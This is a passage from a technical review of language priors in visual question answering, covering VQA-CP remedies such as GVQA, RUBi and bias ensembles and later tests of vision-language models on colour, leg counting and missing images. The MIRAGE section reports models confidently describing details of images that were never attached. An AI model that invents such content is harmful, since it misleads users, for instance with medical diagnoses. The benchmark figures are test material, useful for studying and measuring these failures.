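A neural module network combines small specialised parts according to the grammar of the question. A stacked attention network (SAN) weights the image regions twice in succession. Every method in the table lost between 23 and 32 points. The program that gives the most common training answer for each question type would have scored zero if annotators always agreed.

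Earlier evidence, such as the correlation between accuracy and distance from the training examples, was observational. VQA-CP comes close to a controlled experiment because it changes the answer frequencies in training while keeping the models, the annotators and the kind of photograph the same. But the test now also contains combinations of question type and answer that the model has never seen, and a model could fail on these because it generalises badly, even if it has no particular preference for common answers.

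The yes/no questions help to separate these explanations. A model that recognised nothing and guessed without preference would score at least 50% on them. MCB's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 81.62% on VQA-1.0 to 37.96% on VQA-CP v1, and CNN+LSTM's fell from 79.82% to 34.53%. To score that far below chance, a model must be choosing the wrong answer systematically. For example, the usual answer to "Is there a" questions in VQA-CP v1 is "no" in training and "yes" in the test, and all the models lost about 70% on them. This is strong evidence that the answer frequencies in training cause the models' answers.

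On questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, MCB evidently relied less on the prior and more on the image than CNN+LSTM did. Its accuracy fell from 52.16% to 39.90%, while CNN+LSTM's fell from 40.54% to 17.42%. On number questions in VQA-CP v1, MCB got almost nothing from the image, scoring 11.80% compared with 11.07% for the question-only model.

### A model that separates recognising from choosing

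The same paper introduced GVQA (Grounded Visual Question Answering), a model designed so that it cannot easily answer from the prior. It is based on the idea that a question contains two kinds of information: what to look for in the image and what kind of answer to give. GVQA processes these in separate parts, while most models mix them.

For "What color is the dog?", one part of the model receives the question without its opening words, finds the dog and runs about 2,000 small classifiers on that region. These might report "black", "dog" and "furry". A second part receives the whole question, without the image, and predicts which of 50 groups of similar answers the question calls for, here colours. A third part combines the two results and returns "black", the only recognised concept that is a colour. Because the first part never receives the words "What color is the", it has little opportunity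 to learn that "white" is the usual answer to questions that begin that way.

To answer a yes/no question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", GVQA extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether the classifiers found any in the image.

GVQA, which builds on SAN, scored 39.23% on VQA-CP v1 and 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with SAN's 26.88% and 24.96%. Nearly all the improvement came from yes/no questions, where accuracy on VQA-CP v1 rose from 35.34% to 64.72%. On questions with other kinds of answer, it rose only from 24.70% to 24.86%. When an ordinary LSTM replaced the component that extracts the word to check, yes/no accuracy fell to 35.96%. So the checking procedure helped a lot, while separating the colour from the kind of answer brought little measurable gain. GVQA did worse than SAN on the ordinary tests, by 4.74 points on VQA-1.0 and 3.78 on VQA v2.0.

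### Training against an adversary

GVQA requires a special architecture. Later remedies leave the model as it is and change its training. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attach a small question-only network, the adversary, to the vector that represents the question. The adversary tries to predict the answer from this vector alone. The main model tries to answer correctly while making the adversary fail, by minimising

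L(main) − λ L(adversary).

Here L(main) and L(adversary) are the cross-entropy losses of the two networks, and λ sets the weight of the adversary's loss. In practice, the gradient from the adversary changes sign before it reaches the question encoder, which removes information that would help the adversary from the vector.

If λ is too large, the vector loses even the information that a "What color" question needs a colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also point out that it is reasonable to expect a blue sky before seeing the picture, as long as the picture can change the answer. They therefore add a second term that rewards a large difference between the entropy of the adversary's answers and that of the main model's. This difference resembles H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V), the most the image can lower the loss, although the two networks' outputs give only a rough estimate of it.

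With both terms, SAN's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 24.96% to 33.29%, and its accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2.0 validation set barely changed (52.41% to 52.31%). UpDn gained only 1.43 points overall. Its accuracy rose by 23.22 points on yes/no questions but fell by 10.57 points on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number.

Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, applied the adversary to another version of UpDn and found a much larger loss of accuracy on familiar answer frequencies. They measured this by testing the same trained model on 10% of the training questions, which they had held back. On VQA-CP v1, the adversary raised the test score from 37.87% to 45.69% but lowered the held-back score from 65.79% to 46.94%. On VQA-CP v2, it helped only when they introduced it gradually. The test score then rose from 38.80% to 42.33%,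 and the held-back score fell from 67.76% to 56.90%.

They also looked at individual answers and found that the adversarially trained model often ignored important words in the question and was influenced by whatever stood out in the image. Losing information about the question may therefore replace one quirk with another, since a model that answers with the most conspicuous colour is also failing to use the question.

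### RUBi and two bananas

Cadene and colleagues also use a question-only branch, but theirs changes the main model's scores instead of its question vector. For each candidate answer k, the branch produces a mask m(k) between 0 and 1, which multiplies the main model's raw score z(k):

masked score(k) = m(k) × z(k).

During training, the loss depends on the masked scores. After training, the researchers discard the branch and use the raw scores. They named the method RUBi, for "reducing unimodal biases".

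They illustrate it with the question "What color is the banana?". The branch has learned that "yellow" is likely and gives it a mask of 0.8. The table reproduces their losses in a simplified case with two candidate answers, a mask of 0.2 for "green", and raw scores chosen to match those losses. The losses use natural logarithms.

| | Yellow banana | Green banana |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score for "yellow" | 4.2 | 1.4 |
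| Raw score for "green" | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Loss from the raw scores | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Masked score for "yellow" | 3.36 | 1.12 |
| Masked score for "green" | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Loss from the masked scores | 0.06 | 1.20 |

For the yellow banana, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" from 80% to 94%. The loss on this example is then small, so the model learns little from it. For the green banana, the mask lowers the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 30%, and the loss rises.

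Without the mask, the gradient from each yellow banana pushes the score for "yellow" up by 0.20, and the gradient from each green banana pushes it down by 0.50. With the mask, these pushes become 0.05 and 0.56. Over 80 yellow bananas and 20 green ones, the total push on "yellow" changes from 5.8 upwards to 7.5 downwards. But the mask of 0.2 also reduces the upward push on "green" from each green banana, from 0.50 to 0.14. In this example, RUBi therefore mostly lowers the score for "yellow" and does not strengthen the training signal for "green". The arithmetic also depends on the raw scores being positive. If both were negative, the same mask would favour "green".

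RUBi raised the accuracy of the researchers' own baseline model on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%, but lowered it on the ordinary validation set from 63.10% to 61.16%. It also raised the accuracy of SAN to 37.63% and UpDn to 44.23% on VQA-CP v2. When the test question was "Is this person skiing?", the model trained with RUBi answered "no" 80% of the time, while the baseline almost always answered "yes", the usual answer in training.

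Cadene and colleagues also compared where the models' attention fell with where people looked to answer the same questions. If RUBi made models attend to the right object, the correlation between the two should have increased. It rose from 0.431 to 0.443 for their baseline and from 0.191 to 0.210 for SAN, but fell from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn. These changes are much smaller than the changes in accuracy.

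### Ensembles with a fixed bias model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a model that knows only the question type and keep it fixed. They then train the main model together with it. If the bias model gives answer k the probability b(k) and the main model gives it p(k), the combined probability is proportional to

p(k) × b(k).

Because b already accounts for the prior, the main model does not need to learn it. In the earlier example, the clock detector is right 95% of the time. When it finds no clock, the main model only has to supply the evidence for "no", because the bias model supplies the strong prior for "yes". The bias model is removed after training, so the prior no longer outweighs the detector's evidence and the main model answers "no".

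This works exactly only if the question type and the rest of the input are independent once the answer is known. Clark and colleagues consider that assumption often too strong. In another version, called the learned-mixin, the main model also learns how far to trust the bias model for each example. The combined probability is then proportional to

p(k) × b(k)^g,

where g is never negative. The model can set g close to zero and learn the prior itself after all, so a third version adds a penalty that encourages a larger g.

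A large g can push the main model towards rarer training answers. Suppose "no" is correct for 80% of questions of one type and "yes" for 20%, a ratio of 4 to 1. With g = 2, the bias model contributes a ratio of 16 to 1. To bring the combination back to 4 to 1, the main model has to favour "yes" by 4 to 1 before it uses any information from the image. Used alone, it would then prefer "yes", even though "no" was more common in training. Values above 1 do occur, and g was 5.61 in one reported example, a question beginning with "How many". The VQA version of the method also softens b, which would offset some of this effect.

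They also tried the simplest remedy, giving common answers less weight in the loss. Each training example counts in proportion to 1 − b(a), where a is its correct answer. If 80% of bananas are yellow and 20% are green, each yellow one gets a weight of 0.2 and each green one 0.8, so both colours count equally overall. With more than two possible answers, the weights reduce the skew without removing it. If a kind of question has only one answer in training, there are no other answers to give more weight to.

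On VQA-CP v2, UpDn scored 39.18% with normal training and 40.06% with reweighting. The simple product scored 39.93%, and the learned-mixin scored 48.69% without the penalty and 52.05% with it. Cadene and colleagues tried a correction similar to reweighting, sampling training questions so that all answers were equally common within each question type. This raised their baseline from 38.46% to 42.11%. Correcting the frequencies alone therefore helped, but by less than half as much as RUBi.

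### Scoring well by reversing the prior

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) gave reasons to doubt that such gains reflect better use of the image. The table includes results collected in that paper, which differ by less than 0.1 points from the overall figures Clark and colleagues reported.

| Method | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Ordinary VQA v2.0, all |
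|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 24.96% | 38.35% | 11.14% | 21.74% | 52.02% |
| GVQA | 31.30% | 57.99% | 13.68% | 22.14% | 48.24% |
| UpDn | 39.74% | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% | 63.48% |
| UpDn with adversary and entropy term | 41.17% | 65.49% | 15.48% | 35.48% | 62.75% |
| RUBi's baseline | 38.46% | 42.85% | 12.81% | 43.20% | 63.10% |
| RUBi | 47.11% | 68.65% | 20.28% | 43.18% | 61.16% |
| Learned-mixin | 48.78% | 72.78% | 14.61% | 45.58% | 63.26% |
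| Learned-mixin with penalty | 52.01% | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% | 56.35% |

Almost all of the improvement is on yes/no and number questions. These have the fewest plausible answers, so knowing how the test was made helps most with them. If "no" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "yes" must be the usual answer in the test.

Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that ignores the image and uses only the opening words of the question. It counts how often each answer follows that opening in training, then picks answers at random in inverse proportion. If 80% of the training answers are "yes" and 20% are "no", it answers "no" 80% of the time. The program scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, better than every published method they listed. It scored only 0.02% on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing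 to work.

The published scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% number questions and 56% other questions. A program that used these reversed guesses for yes/no and number questions and an ordinary UpDn for the rest would therefore score about 56%, higher than any method in the table. A simple classifier can sort questions into these types with over 99% accuracy.

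In another demonstration, they trained UpDn normally and then had it always return its second-ranked answer. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.98% to 82.44%, but accuracy on 8,000 held-back training questions of all types fell from 64.73% to 30.90%.

Most real methods do not deliberately reverse the prior, but choosing their settings by test score can have the same result. VQA-CP has no validation set, and many researchers chose settings this way. Grand and Belinkov did so, as did Clark and colleagues for the version with the penalty, who called it an important caveat. Choosing the strength of a penalty on common answers by test score favours settings that overcorrect for the prior.

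The usual check for side effects does not reveal this. Researchers normally reported a second score on VQA v2.0, but for that score they trained a new copy of the model on VQA v2.0's own training set. Answers in that set are more evenly distributed, so a method that reverses the prior has less to reverse and does less damage. The right-hand column of the table is therefore weak evidence of how the model that scored well on VQA-CP would do on ordinary questions.

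To measure the difference, Teney and colleagues built their own simple remedy, which pairs each training question with a random image and penalises the model for giving the original answer. At the strength that worked best on VQA-CP v2, it raised UpDn's test score from 38.82% to 55.37%. A copy retrained on VQA v2.0 lost only 2.69 points on the ordinary validation set, but the VQA-CP model lost 10.49 points on the held-back questions.

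A weaker setting raised accuracy on questions other than yes/no and number questions from 43.95% to 45.99%, but lowered it by 2.26 points on held-back questions of the same kind. Teney and colleagues think this may be a real improvement in generalisation. They recommend judging methods on these questions only and testing the same trained model on both familiar and shifted answers. On these questions in the table, RUBi and the learned-mixin did not improve on their baselines, and the version with the penalty gained less than one point.

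This criticism applies to the remedies, not to the original experiment. Ordinary models scored far below chance on yes/no questions because they followed the training frequencies, and a crude reversal works so well for the same reason.

### Guiding models to the wrong regions

Other remedies use human judgements of which parts of the image matter. HINT takes maps of where people looked and penalises the model if ranking the regions by their influence on its answer gives a different order from the maps. SCR, in the version tested here, takes the important regions from written explanations and penalises the model if a wrong answer depends on them more than the correct answer does. If these methods work as intended, their results should depend on which regions are chosen.

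Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by training UpDn in three ways: with the relevant regions, with inverted importance scores that made irrelevant regions count most, and with random scores that changed on every pass through the data.

| Training | VQA-CP v2, training questions | VQA-CP v2, test | Ordinary VQA v2.0 validation |
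|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random regions | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, relevant regions | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random regions | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |
| Penalty on every answer | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

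The choice of regions made almost no difference to the VQA-CP score. Models trained on relevant regions also tended to get the same questions right as those trained on irrelevant or random ones, with agreement of around 90%. On the ordinary test, relevant regions may have helped HINT by one or two points, but they gave SCR no consistent advantage.

All the versions score lower on the training questions. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training weakens the prior the model has learned, which helps when the test reverses that prior. They checked this with the method in the last row, which uses no information about regions. For 1% of the training questions, it adds a term to the loss that pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. This improved the VQA-CP score about as much as HINT and SCR did.

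The similar gains could also come from the choice of training questions. HINT and SCR train further only on questions with human annotations, and Teney and colleagues noticed that the answers in the human-attention data are closer to the test answers than those in the rest of the training data. Models trained with random regions would benefit from this too. But the penalty on every answer worked nearly as well when applied to the whole training set (48.2%), so a large gain does not require this selection of questions.

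Relevant regions did change what the models relied on, though not by much. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often the region that most affected a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones. It was for 29.76% of correct answers with HINT and 19.78% with SCR, both higher than for the versions with irrelevant or random regions. Shrestha and colleagues still think guiding models to the right region is worth pursuing, but say researchers need better ways to test whether it has worked. Their experiment covered only HINT and SCR, so it does not show how RUBi or the ensembles achieve their gains.

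### Replies and broader tests

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such experiments underestimate how much it helps to guide models to relevant regions. The models receive image features extracted by another network, and these features often misrepresent or omit the relevant object. If the features for the right region do not show a can as red, directing the model to that region cannot help it answer "red". They find that guidance can be much more effective when this problem is corrected. This is compatible with the results for irrelevant regions, because guidance can work in principle even if it did not produce the gains that researchers had credited to it.

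Two later benchmarks make it harder for a model to score well by reversing the prior. One of them, GQA-OOD, which Kervadec and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the training data unchanged and compares accuracy on rare and common answers within groups of similar questions. A model that simply avoids common answers would show a gain on the rare ones and a loss on the common ones. The models they tested still did worse on rare answers, and three methods for reducing bias did not solve the problem.

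VQA-VS, by Si and colleagues (2022), has several shifted test sets, which target shortcuts in the question, in the image, or in combinations of the two. Methods built for one kind of shortcut did not improve results on all of them. Such methods had also done little to improve UpDn's results on VQA-CE's counterexamples.

RUBi, the ensembles and the reweighting method also need labelled training data to learn the prior they are meant to discount. This is easy for a model trained only on VQA-CP, because its prior comes from the same questions. But a vision-language model may be biased towards answering "yellow" for bananas before any VQA training, so the answer frequencies in its VQA training data could be a poor guide to what needs discounting.

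## Priors that come from pretraining instead of labels

In a common design for vision-language models, a vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a connecting layer converts these into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, which contains many facts about how things look, such as that chickens have two legs and the US flag has 50 stars (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025, *Vision Language Models are Biased*). According to *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the paired images and text for fine-tuning such models are several orders of magnitude scarcer than text alone.

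The calculation for the clock detector still applies. Suppose a model's training makes "four" 1,000 times as likely as "five" for the number of legs on a dog, and the evidence it extracts from a picture of a five-legged dog favours "five" by 100 to 1. Combining the two leaves "four" ten times as likely as "five", so a model that returns the most probable answer will output "four".

These models no longer choose from a list of 1,000 answers, so they can reply that the picture contains no dog. Balancing the answers in a VQA dataset would not remove the priors they learned from text.

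Training on images may not correct the expectation. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) hypothesizes that the language model initially predicts answers so well that little gradient remains for learning from the image. In CNN+LSTM, by contrast, the image network was trained beforehand and the question network still had to learn. The 2026 paper also shows that the best possible model under the standard training objective does use the image.

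A model may give the usual answer to an unusual picture because its prior outweighed good visual evidence, because it extracted little evidence from the picture, or because the question allows more than one reading. Researchers need controls to tell these explanations apart.

### Naming the colour of a partly coloured apple

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, used pictures whose colours are easy to see. They took black-and-white outline drawings of 220 objects and 25 shapes and filled between 0% and 100% of each with one colour. Each object appeared in its usual colour (a red ant) and in an unusual one (a blue strawberry). The shapes had no usual colour.

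The researchers asked what colour the object in each image was. They also asked for a rule stating how much of an object must be a given colour to count as that colour. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, along with 173 people who each judged 90 pictures.

GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strong colour association. In one example, it set a threshold of 50% and described an apple as mostly white, but still answered "red". When a drawing contained no colour, people and Opus 4.6 never named one, while the other models each did so in 15–25% of cases. No model did this for shapes. When 20% of an object had its usual colour, all five models named that colour for most objects, while about 70% of people's answers were "white".

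People did not follow their stated rules exactly. Those who gave a rule before seeing the pictures set an average threshold of 60% of the picture coloured, but switched from "white" to the colour at about 33%. Those who gave a rule afterwards set it at 52% and had switched at about 26%. When half of the picture was coloured, only about 30% of answers matched the stated rule.

Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. More than 80% of people's answers were consistent with the thresholds they actually used, but this standard is generous because those thresholds come from the same answers. The known overestimate of 10–20% also seems too small to explain the whole gap. The better contrast between people and models is that only people treated apples, blue strawberries and pentagons alike.

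Poor visual perception is unlikely to explain why the models treated objects and shapes differently. When asked what percentage of the pixels had the colour, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6 came close to the true figure. The other three models tended to overestimate it, which could explain some of their early switches but not the difference between objects and shapes.

Object drawings also contain more lines than shapes, so the researchers compared pictures with similar amounts of colour. Four of the models still followed their rules 25 to 32 percentage points less often for objects in their usual colour than for shapes. The gap was 5.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 2 points for people, though the gap for people could be due to chance.

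The question is somewhat ambiguous, though, because white in an outline drawing can mean "not coloured in". Calling a partly blue strawberry blue is therefore reasonable. The models also broke their rules more often for objects in unusual colours than for shapes. Nemitz and colleagues think that recognising an object makes its usual colour influence the answer, but for the strawberry that should lead to "red", not "blue". The uncoloured drawings are better evidence of a prior, because a model that calls an uncoloured apple red cannot have got the colour from the picture.

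### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

Counting questions have a correct answer, which makes errors easier to classify. Vo and colleagues made a set of 1,392 images, most of them altered pictures of familiar things. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and to change the logos on cars and shoes. They used programs to add or remove stars and stripes on flags and rows and columns on game boards, and to remove or replace chess pieces. The set also includes optical illusions and grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern.

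The table gives averages over all seven kinds of picture, with the results for legs alone in the last column. The "usual answer" is the one that would be right for the familiar version or, in the grids, for the surrounding pattern.

| Model | Correct | Usual answer | Correct leg counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.59% | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% | 76.79% | 0.00% |
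| GPT-4.1 | 13.88% | 76.62% | 9.52% |
| o3 | 18.50% | 74.81% | 0.92% |
| o4-mini | 20.25% | 73.66% | 0.18% |
| Grok-4 | 17.71% | 54.32% | 2.56% |
| GPT-5 | 30.72% | 57.36% | 4.76% |
| Molmo-72B | 36.39% | 23.92% | 48.90% |
| Moondream-2B | 33.27% | 46.78% | 74.36% |

The first five models answered correctly for every unaltered picture. This shows that they had learned the familiar versions, but not that they could count legs, since a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" from memory.

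The pictures were clear enough for people to count the legs. In a test with 78 participants, those who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted correctly 93.75% of the time. Accuracy was 50% when the animal was shown for 0.2 seconds.

Ambiguous wording explains little of the failure. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be a question about the species, while "Count the legs of this animal" is harder to read that way. Across all the tasks, the first five models had almost the same accuracy with both kinds of wording, 16.45% with the first and 17.65% with the second. Telling them not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised accuracy by only 1.87 points.

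Vo and colleagues tested whether the information about the extra leg reached LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model whose language part has 0.5 billion parameters. A simple classifier given the vision encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. A classifier on the language model's last layer still scored 89.08%. The complete model scored 49.71%, no better than chance, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

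Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. But the classifier was trained on about 5,600 pictures made for this task, and it may have learned to detect traces of image editing as well as legs. The complete model also told four plain rectangles from five with only 65.52% accuracy, so counting was evidently hard for it even without a familiar object. The result may not apply to much larger models.

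Other tests suggest that strong priors and poor counting often occur together. Removing the background raised the first five models' average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of usual answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Correct answers replaced only about half of the usual answers that disappeared, and other errors replaced the rest.

In another test, the researchers showed o4-mini labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal and warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The model then gave the usual number in 13.04% of its answers, down from 97.25%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30% because most of its answers were other wrong numbers. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, though it could have achieved this by guessing "five", which is correct for 68 of the 91 animals.

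The grids show that a usual answer does not have to come from pretraining. Vo and colleagues invented the grid patterns, so no model could have memorised them, but the first five models still averaged only 22.44% accuracy. In 43.45% of cases, they gave the number that would fit the surrounding cells.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar result for counting. GPT-5 answered correctly for 93.2% of the original pictures but only 15.1% of the edited ones, and it gave the usual answer for 84.5% of the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 19.5%. The pattern did not hold for industrial images, where GPT-5 did better on the edited versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), so there is no sign that a prior overrode the visual evidence there.

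More capable models have since replaced most of the commercial models in these tests. *CounterCount* (2026) tests newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of original and altered pictures, and sorts their answers in the same way, as correct, usual or other. It turns off step-by-step reasoning by default, so it may underestimate what the models can do when they reason.

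### Reasoning, tools and pointing

Several results suggest that the counting failures are not a fixed limit. GPT-5 counted 84.72% of the altered chess positions correctly, while the best of the five earlier models reached only 44.10%. When Vo and colleagues compared answers by the length of the model's reasoning, accuracy on some of the questions rose with length to about 40% and then fell, while the share of usual answers kept falling. These are correlations, and a model may reason longer about harder pictures, so the later drop in accuracy does not prove that extra reasoning caused errors.

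The accuracy of o4-mini rose only from 23.18% to 25.08% when it was tested in ChatGPT, where it could crop and enlarge images by running code. But it used these tools for just 29.66% of the questions, and it answered 51.59% of those correctly. The model chose when to use the tools, so those questions may have differed in difficulty from the rest. For legs, accuracy was only 8.33% even with the tools.

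Molmo and Moondream are open models trained to point to objects by giving their coordinates. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters, was 74.36% accurate at counting the altered animals' legs when the number of points it returned was taken as its count. Molmo-72B reached 90.11% on the animals for which it returned points. The pictures therefore contain enough information for a model to count the legs, and having to locate each one probably makes memory less useful. But pointing did not help on every task, as Moondream scored 1.79% on game boards and 0% on the grids.

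Increasing the image resolution made less difference. Tripling it raised the first five models' average accuracy by 2.85 points, though o4-mini gained 5.91. Larger models did not reliably do better either. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer 52.56% of the time, compared with 67.94% for the 72-billion-parameter version. This fits the idea that models with more knowledge have stronger priors, although Vo and colleagues tested only two such pairs of open models.

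### One question, a usual picture and two unusual ones

Workers building VQA v2.0 typically could not find a photograph of a banana that was not yellow. Image generators remove that limit. For a test called ViLP, Luo and colleagues wrote 300 questions and gave each three generated pictures, one with the usual answer and two with unusual ones. For example, they might state that a soccer ball is a sphere and then ask for the shape of the ball in the picture, which could be a ring.

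| Model | Usual picture | Unusual pictures | Unusual pictures, without the added fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.67% | 98.33% | 98.67% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 92.33% | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| GPT-4o | 91.00% | 66.17% | 56.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.33% | 70.00% | 59.33% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 91.67% | 64.00% | 63.17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.00% | 35.33% | 41.50% |

From the question alone, GPT-4o usually gives the expected answer and almost never the unusual ones. People's scores show that the pictures are clear. GPT-4o's 66.17% must therefore come from the pictures, so it often overcame the expectation set by the wording. When a model does fail, it may have fallen back on the expected answer or failed to recognise a strange object, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two.

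The added fact was meant to strengthen the expectation. It lowered LLaVA's score on the unusual pictures but raised GPT-4o's by about ten points. Luo and colleagues suggest that it clarified what the question was about, which would mean that some of the errors without it came from ambiguity.

They also blurred and pixelated the pictures. Accuracy on the usual pictures stayed at only around 50%, though it should have remained high if the models simply relied more on their priors as the evidence got weaker. GPT-4o did worse with a degraded picture than with none, so a poor image can apparently mislead a model as well as make it fall back on its prior.

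As one remedy, Luo and colleagues trained models to favour the correct answer more when given the original picture than when given a corrupted copy. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the unusual pictures from 29.67% to 34.17%. Training it to prefer good answers to bad ones for the same picture raised the score to only 31.34%. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

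### Answering when no image is attached

*MIRAGE* tested how models respond when a question refers to a picture that isn't attached. It used 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without images or any warning that they were missing. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each confidently described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions common in benchmark tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

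This is not a case of a prior overriding sight, because there was nothing to see. It shows that the models often fail to check whether an image is there. The wording encourages the mistake by implying that one is, and training may too. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* notes that the training data never contain missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches a model to object. The paper suggests that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images it considers likely for the question:

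p(a | q) = Σ p(a | v, q) × p̂(v | q), where the sum runs over possible images v.

Here p̂(v | q) is the model's estimate of what the missing image would show. People tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy, so this estimate is skewed towards noteworthy things, much as VQA-1.0's questions were skewed towards visible clock towers. This explanation fits another result in the same paper. *MIRAGE* asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any image. The model named diseases more often than it reported a normal image or gave no diagnosis.

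*MIRAGE* also found that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. The table shows results for three of these benchmarks, MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). Where necessary, the results were calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Model | MMMU-Pro, without / with images | MedXpertQA-MM, without / with images | MicroVQA, without / with images |
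|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% / 76.0% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 43.8% / 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% / 68.0% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 44.9% / 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% / 81.0% | 37.9% / 77.8% | 32.1% / 68.8% |

The paper claims that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. In these counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on the two scientific and medical benchmarks in the right-hand columns. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

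The share of accuracy that a model keeps includes lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, where each question has five options, GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 20% accuracy expected from guessing lowers that share to 52%. Some of that 52% reflects legitimate medical knowledge, since many such questions describe the patient in words. The researchers do not claim that models never use images.

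GPT-5.1 usually did worse when told that the image was missing and that it should guess. On MMMU-Pro, its score fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five. The researchers infer that behaving as if an image were present lets the model use patterns that it cannot use when deliberately guessing. The warning may also simply make the model more cautious, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism.

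Training on a dataset's questions and answers can also teach a model to succeed without images. The same researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA, a chest X-ray dataset with about 573,000 public training questions. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its success is mostly due to label bias of the kind found in VQA-1.0, since it learned from the dataset's own answers.

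Models' accuracy without images varies widely between fields. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested five commercial models in ten fields and found that, for 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Counting a question as correct if any of the five models gets it right inflates this figure. The accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1.2 points in one field to 77.3 in another, so a single average is a poor measure of how much models depend on images.

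A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it is provided. *Mirage Probes* points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the picture, so the paper compares each answer with the one the model gives when the picture is missing. This comparison is only a proxy for reliance on the picture, because a model that looks carefully at a yellow banana gives the same answer as one that guesses its color.

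An external check can catch some of these failures. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 examples and found that they answered confidently without relevant visual evidence in 57.3–75.0% of the cases that measured this. When a separate image network, CLIP, compared the question with the picture and withheld the answer if they did not match, the rate fell to 7.5%. The check correctly classified 83.5% of pictures as related, unrelated, or blank or noisy. It can detect a missing X-ray, but it would not catch a wrong answer about how many legs a five-legged dog has, because the picture matches the question.

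### Saying "yes" to absent objects

Models trained on VQA-1.0 learned to say "yes" because the people who wrote its questions mostly asked about things they could see. Instruction data, the example requests and replies that developers use for fine-tuning, can have a similar skew. *CAST* (2026) cites earlier work that traces the "yes" tendency to instruction datasets in which most examples call for an affirmative answer.

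The standard test for this tendency is POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. Models answer the question "Is there a {object} in the image?" about photographs, and half of the correct answers are "yes". *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes its three versions, which use different absent objects. The random version uses any absent object, the popular version uses objects common in the COCO photographs, and the adversarial version uses objects that often appear with those in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

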